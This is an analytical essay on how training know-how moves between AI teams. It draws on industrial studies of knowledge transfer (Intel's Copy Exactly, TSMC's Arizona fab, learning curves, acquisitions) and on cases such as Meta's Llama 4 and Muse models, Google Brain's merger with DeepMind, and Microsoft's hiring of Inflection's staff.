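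In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues got a result similar to Epoch AI's. Their agents did all the engineering on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among the things the agents lacked. The team plans to repeat the test regularly because better training might give agents these abilities. Two questions are too few to give a success rate.

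### Writing down what experts do

Language models can also help people learn from one another. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on mathematics tutors. The researchers asked GPT-4o to describe how the experts thought, after showing it 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert. They compared its description with a three-step guide that other researchers had made by interviewing expert tutors.

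Novices then replied to new mistakes using one guide, the other, or none, and another model call scored each reply out of 10. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview guide reduced the gap to 0.43, and GPT-4o's guide closed it. When GPT-4o wrote its guide without seeing the conversations, the guide did no better than the interview guide, so its advantage depended on the examples. Limiting GPT-4o's guide to three steps, like the interview guide, also removed the advantage.

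This is good evidence that people's actions can reveal more than their explanations, as Polanyi said. However, GPT-4o's guide made the novices' replies warmer, but not clearly more useful for learning than the interview guide did. An engineer deciding whether to restart a training run would need advice that is more useful.

A lab would also have trouble finding enough examples. The OPT-175B team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times, far fewer than 320, and no novice made a parallel decision at any of those restarts. A frontier lab could collect more examples from its chat messages and the records of many smaller runs. It could also ask newcomers what they would do before showing them what the expert did, which would produce the same kind of paired novice and expert decisions.

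### How much smaller these tasks are

The studies differ a lot in what they let agents do, but all of them worked at a small scale.

| Study | Most chip time for one attempt |
|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | 1 hour on a seventh of a chip |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 40 chip-hours |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 96 chip-hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | 160 chip-hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 192 chip-hours for each paper |
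| Owen and Bye | 3,000 chip-hours |

Training OPT-175B used 992 chips for about two months, or up to 1.4 million chip-hours on older hardware. That is nearly 500 times the largest budget in the table, and OPT-175B is small by current standards.

Within these limits, agents already remove much of the difficulty caused by untidy code, missing settings and undocumented software. A newcomer to another lab's training stack could use an agent to get the small experiments working, explain the odd settings and write the handover notes that nobody had time for. An agent may also choose the next experiment better than either lab's experts when results can be scored quickly and reliably.

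The studies provide much less evidence about knowledge that comes only from large runs. An agent can't gain it within a 40-hour budget, just as Marin's engineers could not learn from their smaller model that the larger one would need QK-Norm. None of these studies tried the experiment needed to find out whether an agent could pass on that kind of experience. A lab would have to give the agent the complete records of several large runs, let it advise another lab's engineers on their next run, and compare its advice with that of people who worked on the original runs.

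## What other industries have measured about transferring know-how

No AI lab has published figures on how long one of its teams took to learn another's methods. Business researchers have collected such figures for decades from shipyards, chip factories, drug companies and pizza shops. Their studies cover far more transfers than Collins could follow, and many of those transfers took place inside one company, as transfers between AI teams would after a merger.

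### Why good practice stays where it is

In large companies, one unit often does a job much better than another. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, mentions that two-to-one gaps between comparable units are fairly common, and that a few are as large as ten to one. When the weaker unit fails to copy the better one, managers usually blame motivation, saying that departments are jealous of each other or reject anything "not invented here". Szulanski tested that explanation against others.

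He studied 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to accounting methods, and each needed many people working together. For every transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that was learning it and a third party, and got 271 back. The respondents rated how much trouble they had at each of four stages: deciding on the transfer, preparing for it, getting satisfactory results after the first day of use, and making the practice routine. They also rated nine possible barriers.

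Szulanski then calculated which weighted combination of barriers best matched the reported trouble. A larger weight means the barrier counted for more.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organization gives little support | 0.10 |
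| The recipient doubts the source's competence or honesty | 0.09 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient is poor at keeping new routines | −0.25 |

The three largest barriers all concern knowledge or the channel it passes through, and they remained the largest when Szulanski repeated the calculation with more of the questionnaires. The negative weight at the bottom surprised him, and his explanation is that a unit that is good at keeping routines also keeps its old ones, which it has to unlearn first. An AI team with a polished training stack may find it just as hard to give up.

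The study shows only correlations, and it largely missed transfers that companies had abandoned. The same people rated the barriers and the difficulty of the transfer, so those who had just been through a painful one may have judged the recipient unready in hindsight. A questionnaire is also a poor way to detect the withholding that Collins found among the laser physicists, since few managers would report that they had kept something back. The study therefore probably gives too little weight to the source's motivation.

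The result on absorptive capacity is easier to believe because it fits what happened in other fields. It should also hold for model training, since it doesn't depend on machinery and some of the practices studied were ways of writing software.

### What a team must already know

The term "absorptive capacity" comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). In their view, a company that does its own research gains the results and also becomes better at using other people's research.

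Cohen and Levinthal divide the ability to use outside knowledge into recognizing the value of new information, assimilating it, and applying it commercially. A team can fail at any of these. Marin's engineers understood QK-Norm but did not recognize that they needed it. A small start-up might recognize the value of a frontier lab's reinforcement learning method and understand the code, but have no model large enough to use it on.

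Absorptive capacity also builds on itself. A company that never invested in a field may be unable to tell when something important happens there, and so may keep neglecting it. Absorptive capacity is therefore a property of particular teams and subjects more than of a whole company. Two frontier labs would both have plenty of it for pretraining on text, but if only one had worked seriously on robotics or video, for example, the other could be close to a beginner there.

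If both labs are strong, the largest barrier in Szulanski's table would mostly be gone. The labs would still have to deal with methods nobody can fully explain and with a relationship that begins in rivalry. Bonuses for sharing would do little to make the methods easier to explain.

### Intel's rule of copying first

Chip manufacturing is the closest industrial parallel to model training. A factory, or fab, follows a recipe that takes each silicon wafer through a long series of steps, which affect one another in ways engineers only partly understand. The usual measure of success is yield, the share of finished chips that work, and a company opening a new fab wants it to match the old fab's yield as soon as possible.

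Intel used to let engineers improve a process while they moved it to another factory. For the generation of chips with features one micron wide, two factories made so many changes that they needed months of emergency work to catch up with the first. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting Intel's output in that generation. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original factory's yield.

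In the early 1990s Intel adopted the opposite rule, which it called Copy Exactly. It works as follows.

1. Engineers copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They may depart from the original only if copying is physically impossible, as with the different mains voltage in Europe, or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.
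2. They audit the first machine of each type and write down every remaining difference, with the risk it poses.
3. They compare the two sites at four levels, in order: the gases, temperatures and pressures that go into each machine; the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film; small test circuits; and the finished chip.
4. If the sites fail to match at any level, engineers look for the cause. They may not adjust some other setting to compensate, because that could disturb something nobody is measuring.
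5. Anyone can still propose an improvement, but it has to go into the development line and the factories together, normally within a week.
6. Once the new factory runs steadily at high volume, its own engineers take the lead in improving the process.

When Intel moved the first generation this way, two new factories matched the development line's yield from the start. By the late 1990s, Intel expected a new factory to match that yield on its first trial wafers. So the time to reach normal yield had fallen from about a year to almost nothing, although building the factory and copying its equipment still took a long time.

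The method also made faults easier to find. When engineers discovered a subtle defect in the metal lines of some chips, they had only a short list of differences between the sites to check, and within a week they traced the defect to a typing error in a recipe. Hugging Face found SmolLM3's faulty random seed in much the same way, by ruling out the other differences from an older model.

Engineers disliked the rule because their training had taught them to improve things and to see copying as cheating. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), the transcript of a Stanford talk, an Intel leader describes the meeting where he imposed it. The 21 people present asked whether they could vote, and he said they could, but that he had 22 votes.

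Intel reported its own figures, and no one ran a matching set of factories under the old rule for comparison. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, noted that almost every chipmaker knew of the method and that most of Intel's competitors rejected it. The method had a drawback, because Intel had to fill new factories with the older equipment it had used in development.

Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation partly funded, built a mathematical model to find out when freezing a process makes sense. In simplified form, it assumes that

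change in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × recipe change

Here a is how easily engineers can learn the process, and b is how much of their knowledge each change makes obsolete. Changing the recipe can lower costs in the long run, but it also sets learning back. In the model, postponing changes can be worthwhile even if they are free. Freezing the recipe is best when the team starts with little knowledge of the process, learning is difficult, the product has a short life and demand is growing fast.

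A team that takes over a rival's training stack meets most of those conditions. Frontier models stay current for months, and the newcomers know little about why the stack was built the way it was. The four levels of matching also have fairly obvious equivalents in model training. Engineers could first check that the two systems feed the model the same tokens in the same order with the same settings. They could then compare the loss and gradients over a few dozen steps, the results of a small ablation, and finally the test scores of a full model. If the loss came out slightly too high, the rule against compensating would keep them from hiding the difference by changing the learning rate.

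A lab that keeps its old data centre has no equivalent of the pipes and pumps. The rule's more serious limit is that Intel's engineers did not apply it to developing new processes, which takes experiment and invention, as does most of the work at a frontier lab.

### TSMC's factory in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, moved one of the world's most advanced chipmaking processes from Taiwan to Phoenix, Arizona. Construction in Phoenix began in April 2021. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) reports that hundreds of American recruits began arriving at a TSMC plant in Tainan that same month for 12 to 18 months of training. Chamber Business News' *TSMC preps workforce, navigates inflation* later reported that more than 600 had returned after one to two years away.

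Hundreds of staff and family members also relocated from Taiwan to help start the Arizona plant, Jensen reported in the Phoenix Business Journal. In July 2023, TSMC postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said this was because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, in a statement quoted in Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. The company sent hundreds more experienced people from Taiwan, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. There were also disputes over safety and management, and TSMC didn't reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023.

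Progress at TSMC's Arizona plant was quick once the machines were running. The plant made its first engineering wafers in April 2024, using a process TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years. Six months later, the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the plant's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan, according to a participant cited in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024). High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, which TSMC described as ahead of schedule, referring to its revised schedule.

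TSMC had billions of dollars in American subsidies at stake and good reason to report success. Its later claims about yield at its Arizona plant were more modest. It called the yield "comparable" to Taiwan's, and in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that yield and defect density were "almost equal to Taiwan". But customers test the chips they buy, and Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the plant was contributing to profits by July 2026. A large gap in yield would be hard to reconcile with that.

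Most of the three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production went to building and equipping the chip factory, which has no counterpart in a merger of AI labs. The six months from first wafers to matching yields is a better guide to how fast know-how transfers, but it leaves out the training done during construction. Most of those trainees were new graduates who had never run a fab, so experienced AI engineers should need less than the 12 to 18 months that TSMC allowed for training, though how much less is a guess.

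In December 2025, Sohail reported in *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* that TSMC was again sending Arizona staff to Taiwan, this time to learn two newer processes. Engineers who had mastered one generation evidently needed more direct contact to learn the next. In AI a generation lasts a year or less, so what engineers learned from a single round of visits after a merger would probably go out of date quickly.

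### Learning curves and forgetting

Economists have a standard way to describe how a workforce improves with practice:

y = a × Q^b

Here y is the labour needed for the latest unit, a is the labour needed for the first one, Q is the number made so far, and b is a negative number. On a typical curve, each doubling of Q cuts the labour per unit by about 20%. If experience fades, Q overstates what the workforce still knows. Linda Argote, Dennis Epple and their colleagues therefore replaced it with a stock of knowledge, K:

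K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + output this month

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated λ, the fraction of a yard's stock of know-how that remains after a month without work, where 1 means nothing is lost. For the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships to a standard design during the Second World War, λ was about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep only about 3% of its stock, since 0.75¹² is about 0.03.

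Losing 97% of the stock is less severe than it sounds, because it undoes five doublings, which on a 20% curve would roughly triple the labour per ship. The yard would still be ahead of where it began and would win back the early doublings quickly. The estimate is also disputed. Peter Thompson reworked the Liberty ship records in 2007 with better data and found much slower forgetting. Both analyses support the general pattern seen with Fogbank, that skill fades when production stops.

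Shipyards that opened later started out more productive than the first yards had. The plans and methods available when they opened already reflected a good deal of experience. After opening, however, these yards gained little from what other yards were learning.

Know-how transfers more easily within a single plant. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) studied a truck factory that added a second shift and found that much, though not all, of the first shift's learning carried over. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found a stronger effect at a car plant, where a new shift almost immediately made as few defects as the experienced one. The new workers had not been through the early months of mistakes, but they inherited machines, procedures and a layout that others had already corrected.

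Most of a lab's corrections are in its software, which a new team can inherit. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment on the knowledge that stays with people. In the experiment, learning from one production start-up carried over to the next. The paper also examined how watching and imitating others affected this carry-over.

Ownership also affects whether know-how spreads. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 pizza shops belonging to ten franchise owners, all selling the same products under the same brand. Shops learned from others with the same owner but not from those with a different one. Shops with a common owner had more reason to phone each other, meet and compare results. This suggests a merger could help two labs share know-how, but those shops had never been competitors, and labs that had competed would take time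 to develop the same habits.

The exact rates of forgetting should not carry over to AI, because they come from manual work and the wartime shipyards had high staff turnover. An AI lab's code also stays the same when nobody is using it. But the models change while its engineers are away, so their judgement may fade for that reason instead.

### What acquisitions do to inventors

Most of the factory studies are about companies copying their own methods with their own staff. An acquisition gives the acquired staff a new employer, and often new work, just when that employer most needs them to teach.

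Kapoor and Lim (2007) compared the patents of inventors at acquired semiconductor companies with those of similar inventors elsewhere. After the acquisition, the acquired inventors produced less than inventors at independent companies. Kapoor and Lim attribute the fall to disrupted working routines and to weaker incentives, since one person's work affects the fortunes of a large company less than those of a small one. Szulanski's low weights for motivation may therefore apply better to a settled company than to one that has just been acquired.

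Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006) found that inventors in acquired drug companies patented less when the buyer absorbed the company into its own organization. The drop was largest among inventors who had lost the most status or had been central to the old company's network of collaborators. These are often the people whose knowledge a buyer wants. An AI lab that made another team's senior researchers report to its own could similarly make the people it was trying to learn from less productive.

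Both studies count patents, which measure inventions, not teaching. An inventor who spent a year explaining old methods to new colleagues would patent less, even though the teaching might help the company more. Patents would be an even worse measure for AI labs, which keep many of their best methods secret. But the findings about status and disrupted routines have no obvious link to factories or equipment, so they should apply to researchers of any kind.

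J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* uses American government employment records to compare people who joined a company because it bought their start-up with similar people it hired in the usual way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike regular hires, didn't choose their new employer.

These rates matter most when a few people hold much of the knowledge, as OpenAI's remark about retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people suggests. If five engineers understand a training stack well and each decides independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 47% at an annual departure rate of 12%, and 86% at a rate of 33%. In practice, the decisions are not independent, because colleagues often leave together, and a frontier lab can offer its key staff far more money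 to stay than most buyers of start-ups do. But a merged company that planned to spread the teaching over a year would still have to expect some of the teachers to leave before it was finished.

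## What happened when AI researchers moved and AI labs merged

Researchers who leave an AI lab keep their judgement but have to leave the code behind. Several groups have left since 2021, and the time each took to build a good model gives some idea of how much know-how they took with them. A few companies have also merged AI teams, or hired almost everyone from one, which is closer to what two frontier labs would go through.

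### Teams that left and started again

The table shows how many months each team took to release a model that roughly matched one a leading lab was already selling. Which model counts as a match is partly a matter of judgement.

| Team | Where its leaders came from | Start | First competitive model | Months | Compute | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 | Not published; $124 million raised by May 2021 | Near GPT-3.5, on the day GPT-4 came out |
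| xAI | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and others | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 8 | Rented chips, number not published | Ahead of GPT-3.5, well behind GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Meta and DeepMind | April 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 8 | Not published; €105 million raised by June 2023 | Level with GPT-3.5, when GPT-4 was nine months old |
| Reka | Google, DeepMind and others | 2023 | Reka Flash, early 2024 | Under 12 | Rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips | Level with GPT-3.5 |
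| Meta Superintelligence Labs | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Scale AI | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 | Not published, but one of the largest budgets in the industry | 52 on an index where the leaders scored 57 |

Four of the five teams needed less than a year, but none had caught up with the leader by then. The three teams that started in 2023 matched GPT-3.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-4.

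Anthropic was faster than its 26 months suggest. Several of its founders had been main authors on the GPT-3 paper, and by December 2021 the company was publishing experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. It finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. The later teams also had much more to read, including DeepMind's finding about how large a model should be and Meta's first Llama papers, so their speed did not come only from what they remembered.

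Later results seem to have depended more on money. Anthropic took about three years to release a model that beat GPT-4 on most published tests. xAI reached the top of a public ranking in under two years, after building a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. Mistral, whose founders were just as experienced, had far less to spend and has not led. The table also leaves out teams that gave up or sold themselves before they matched anyone, so it makes starting again look easier than it is.

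### What Tay could not take with him

Yi Tay co-led some of Google's early work on large language models before co-founding Reka. In his essay *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, he describes what he lost and what he kept in the move.

When Tay moved from Google to Reka, he lost the tools he had worked with. At Google he had trained models on TPUs, the company's own chips, using software written by some of the best-known researchers in the field. One job there trained a 20-billion-parameter model for a month without failing, after somebody accidentally left it running. Reka rented Nvidia chips from several providers, and some clusters broke down every few hours. Others saved checkpoints so slowly that the job timed out. Tay could rarely tell in advance how well a cluster would work, even when the chips were the same model. Some providers also deleted checkpoints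 by mistake, much as Meta's provider had once deleted the whole cluster used to train OPT.

Tay also spent his first months struggling with everyday programming tools that most engineers outside Google know well. Google had published some of its training code, but the code had less support outside the company and was awkward for Reka engineers who had not come from Google. The team chose PyTorch instead, which was easier for most of them but not for Tay.

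Tay kept his intuition. A large company can test a recipe on a small model, try the best versions on a larger one, and repeat this several times. Reka could not afford that, so the team changed many settings at once and relied on instinct. It needed only a few short ablations before training Reka Flash, a 21-billion-parameter model. Tay thinks experience narrowed the search, which would mean it lowered K, the experiment multiplier described earlier. He also admits that the gambles "fortunately turned out well", and teams whose gambles failed are less likely to write about them.

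After 18 months he went back to work for his old manager, as he announced in *Returning to Google DeepMind*. Less than a year later he was co-leading work on the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so his time away from Google's tools evidently did little lasting harm to his work.

Engineers in a merged company would keep their tools at first. If the company then moved everyone to one lab's training stack, the other lab's engineers would be in roughly Tay's position at Reka, except that they could ask the people who built the stack.

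### What a departing researcher may keep

Trade-secret law similarly distinguishes between tools and intuition. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab's code, data mix and hyperparameter tables can qualify, but an employee's general skill and experience do not, and she may use them anywhere.

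A court can't use the US Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop someone from taking a job. It can restrict what they do there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know. California, where most American frontier labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Britain is more willing to enforce them, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff there from joining rivals for up to a year. After a year, many of the details they remember would be out of date, but their judgement would probably still be good.

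An engineer who memorised a secret learning-rate schedule and typed it out at her next job could be as liable as one who copied the file, but copying is much easier to prove. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber, accusing a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left, and Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. Knowledge of failed experiments is the hardest to protect. The law can cover it, but a researcher who has watched a method fail can propose something else without saying why.

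A lab that hires a researcher from another lab therefore gains their judgement but not the other lab's documents, while a merger provides both and removes the legal risk of discussing them. Merged teams could probably move faster than the teams that had to start again, if they are willing to work together.

### How Meta's Llama 4 went wrong

Meta has made the most expensive attempt to hire this kind of judgement. It released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception, and held back the largest, Behemoth. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better benchmark scores.

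In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blamed Behemoth's failure on four things. The first was chunked attention, which saves memory by dividing text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token could not draw on anything before the start of its own block, which made it harder for the model to follow a chain of thought that spanned several blocks. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

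Another problem was how Behemoth routed tokens. Behemoth was a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its groups of parameters, called experts. The software usually picks the most suitable experts for each token, but Behemoth's picked the most suitable tokens for each expert. This keeps the chips evenly busy during training but works badly when the model is writing, because each expert then has very few tokens to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training, and the model came out worse than one that had used it from the start.

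Meta also changed its data during the run, from public collections to text from its own web crawler. The new text was probably better, but the team had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates, because nobody had tried the process at that scale. Finally, researchers pursued competing ideas and no leader chose between them, so some design choices went into the model without proper ablations.

This analysis comes from outside Meta. If it is right, Meta made mistakes about what to test and when to change a run in progress, but did not lack explicit knowledge. Google had published the unusual routing method in 2022, and Meta had the records of OPT and three generations of Llama. Most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, including two of Mistral's founders, had left by 2025, and Meta had lost their judgement about what to test and when to change a run.

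### What Meta's money bought

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Scale's staff included specialists in testing models, whom Meta badly needed. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a researcher at $200 million over four years. By the end of June, Meta had hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*).

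Meta could not hire everyone it wanted, despite the money it offered. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined.

The new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training stack and released Muse Spark, Meta's first reasoning model, in April 2026. Meta kept the model small to check its methods before training anything larger. Kahn reports Meta's claim that the new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, with less than a tenth of the compute. The hires don't account for all of that saving, because DeepSeek and others had published a year's worth of improvements in the meantime and Maverick was a weak model to compare with.

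Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one index. Meta's three main results look like this.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leading score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, in limited preview | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| November, on a revised index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 | 21 |

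The April scores come from LabIndex and the September ones from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) and its companion piece on Claude Fable 5.1. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Wonder's score as 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led by then, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

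Meta did not suddenly fall behind in the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 27 October, and 60% of it now rests on tests with private questions or answers. At that point Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, 14 points ahead of Muse Wonder. Fable 5.2, released two weeks later, increased that gap to 21 points. The revision also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, so it seems to have spread out the scores for everyone.

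The wider gap may still be more accurate, because labs can't prepare for private tests as easily as for public ones. Even in April, Kan and colleagues found that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models on most benchmarks. They tried version 1.1 in July and judged it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released before Muse Spark.

The comparison is unfair to Meta in two ways. Artificial Analysis' score of 44 does not cover the companion model, Muse Wonder Full, which might do better. Fable 5.2 also cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting, compared with $6.95 for Muse Wonder, so part of its lead comes from spending more on each answer. Meta does well among cheaper models, where Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 for about a third of the cost per task.

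### What else might explain the gap

Tacit knowledge is only one possible reason why Meta was still behind after 16 months. Compute is another. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI chips than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, but many of those chips serve advertisements and recommendations. Prometheus, the huge data centre where Meta trained Muse Wonder, was only partly running in July. Meta reports in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that its larger base models made the new series better at unfamiliar tasks, but the team had little chance to benefit from such models before the autumn.

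Meta was also late in preparing data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had been buying coding tasks and having its own engineers write them for more than a year before Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work in late May 2026, a few months before Muse Wonder. Meta also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Kan and colleagues explain that a language model can write most of the rules for grading a task when it has thousands of recordings of people doing nearly the same one. Like GPT-4o's study of the mathematics tutors, this method draws on what people do rather than how they describe it. Meta could use it to capture how its engineers monitor a training run, though there is no sign that it has.

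How a lab is organized also matters. Interconnects argues that a large lab can do plenty of good research and still fail to combine it into one good model, especially when senior managers insist on including their own team's work. In March 2026, while Muse Spark was still unfinished, Meta created a second AI engineering unit under a different executive. Fortune (2026) described staff as "whiplashed" by the changes. One of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's computing team in April had quit by July.

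The hires had a harder task than merged teams would. They came from several labs with different training stacks, could not lawfully bring any of those stacks with them, and had to agree on a new one while building it. In nine months they took Meta from a failed model to one a few points behind the leaders. That is quick, but nobody knows how Meta's old team would have done with the same budget and another year of published research. The case shows that hiring experts, even for extraordinary pay, did not bring Meta level with the frontier within 16 months, but it is much weaker evidence that unwritten knowledge was what Meta lacked.

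### Google Brain and DeepMind

The best example of a merger between strong AI teams is Google's. In April 2023 it combined Brain, its in-house research group, with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, though it did not unite everything at once.

| Date | Months after the announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Before | The two labs began working together on Gemini |
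| April 2023 | 0 | Both came under one chief executive, Demis Hassabis |
| December 2023 | 8 | Google released the first Gemini models |
| April 2024 | 12 | Model-building teams still in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind |
| August 2024 | 15 | A test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro topped Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes |
| October 2024 | 18 | The team behind the Gemini app moved to Google DeepMind |
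| March 2025 | 23 | Gemini 2.5 Pro took a clear lead in the same ranking |

The joint model came first, then shared management, then the remaining researchers and finally the product team. Starting with a model gave people from both labs a reason to compare methods and a way to see whose worked better.

Eight months is probably the better measure of how long the two labs took to work together productively, though it is slightly low because they had started before the announcement. The 15 to 23 months before Gemini led also include the time it took to overtake OpenAI, which kept improving. Among the labs that now consistently train good models, Google took the longest to find a way of working that suited it, according to Interconnects, which mentions Google's reorganizations and muddled launches.

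Two separate frontier labs that merged would have some disadvantages that Google Brain and DeepMind did not. Those two had competed for years, but they had the same owner, trained on the same TPUs and used much of the same software, so neither had to learn an unfamiliar training stack from scratch. However, the chatbots of 2023 were new to both, so they had to learn a new kind of product as well as each other's methods.

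Google's lead did not last either. By July 2026, Kan and colleagues described the frontier as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 50, which was 8 points behind Opus 5.5.

### OpenAI's half-year on pretraining

Google returned to the front in November 2025 with Gemini 3. The Information attributed the model's quality to better pretraining and noted that OpenAI had recently struggled with it. On 1 December Chen said OpenAI had spent the previous six months concentrating on pretraining and "building that muscle", which included assembling what he called a superstar team. He said OpenAI now had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and could easily match Google on pretraining.

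OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest pretraining effort until then, in February 2025. Within a few months, its leaders felt they had to rebuild the company's pretraining skill, even though it still had the files and most of the staff. Chen's account suggests this was because OpenAI had bet heavily on reasoning more than two years earlier, and people busy with one kind of training get less practice at another. Google may also have raised the standard.

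The six-month figure is one of the few from inside a frontier lab on how long this kind of learning takes. It describes an expert team working with its own code and records, so it includes almost no time for learning another team's methods. Chen was also speaking a few days after a rival's successful launch, so he had a strong incentive to assure listeners that OpenAI had caught up.

He also told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploratory research than for training the models it releases. That would put its K above 2, although some of the research is for models it will train much later. He called AI a shallow field, in which a newcomer who spends three to six months on a project such as reproducing a known result can then reach the frontier quickly. He was advising people who find the subject intimidating, and he probably meant understanding the research more than carrying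 out a large training run.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, a start-up whose latest model had come close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests. The recruits included two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, but did not formally buy the company. Britain's competition regulator decided that taking on a team together with its know-how could count as a merger, then allowed the deal.

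Microsoft AI released its first large language model for public testing 17 months after the deal, and it ranked only 13th on Chatbot Arena. In June 2026, 27 months after the deal, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that a newer model, MAI-Thinking-1, was competitive on a wide range of benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not from Anthropic's strongest line of models.

A team that had already built a good model should not have needed that long to build another. The delay was most likely because Microsoft did not urgently need one. It could already sell OpenAI's models, and until late 2025 its contract with OpenAI limited how far it could pursue the most advanced AI on its own. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast Inflection's staff could have taught their methods to Microsoft.

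Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology are a more revealing case because they gave it far more of a frontier lab's work than any other outsider could use, but not the lab's staff. Kan and colleagues conclude that Microsoft failed to use this access effectively. If so, legal rights and files were not enough. However, Microsoft's lack of urgency may also explain the failure, and outsiders don't know how much of OpenAI's training code its engineers have seen.

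### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026 and later bought Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own, so the xAI deal combined money and management more than training methods. About half of xAI's 12 founders had left by around the time of that deal.

The purchase of Cursor is more like a transfer of know-how. Cursor's engineers had already trained coding models and had watched large numbers of programmers accept or reject a model's suggestions, while xAI had pretraining experience and far more chips. By early December SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build, after xAI's models, but the renaming isn't evidence that the two teams have learned each other's methods.

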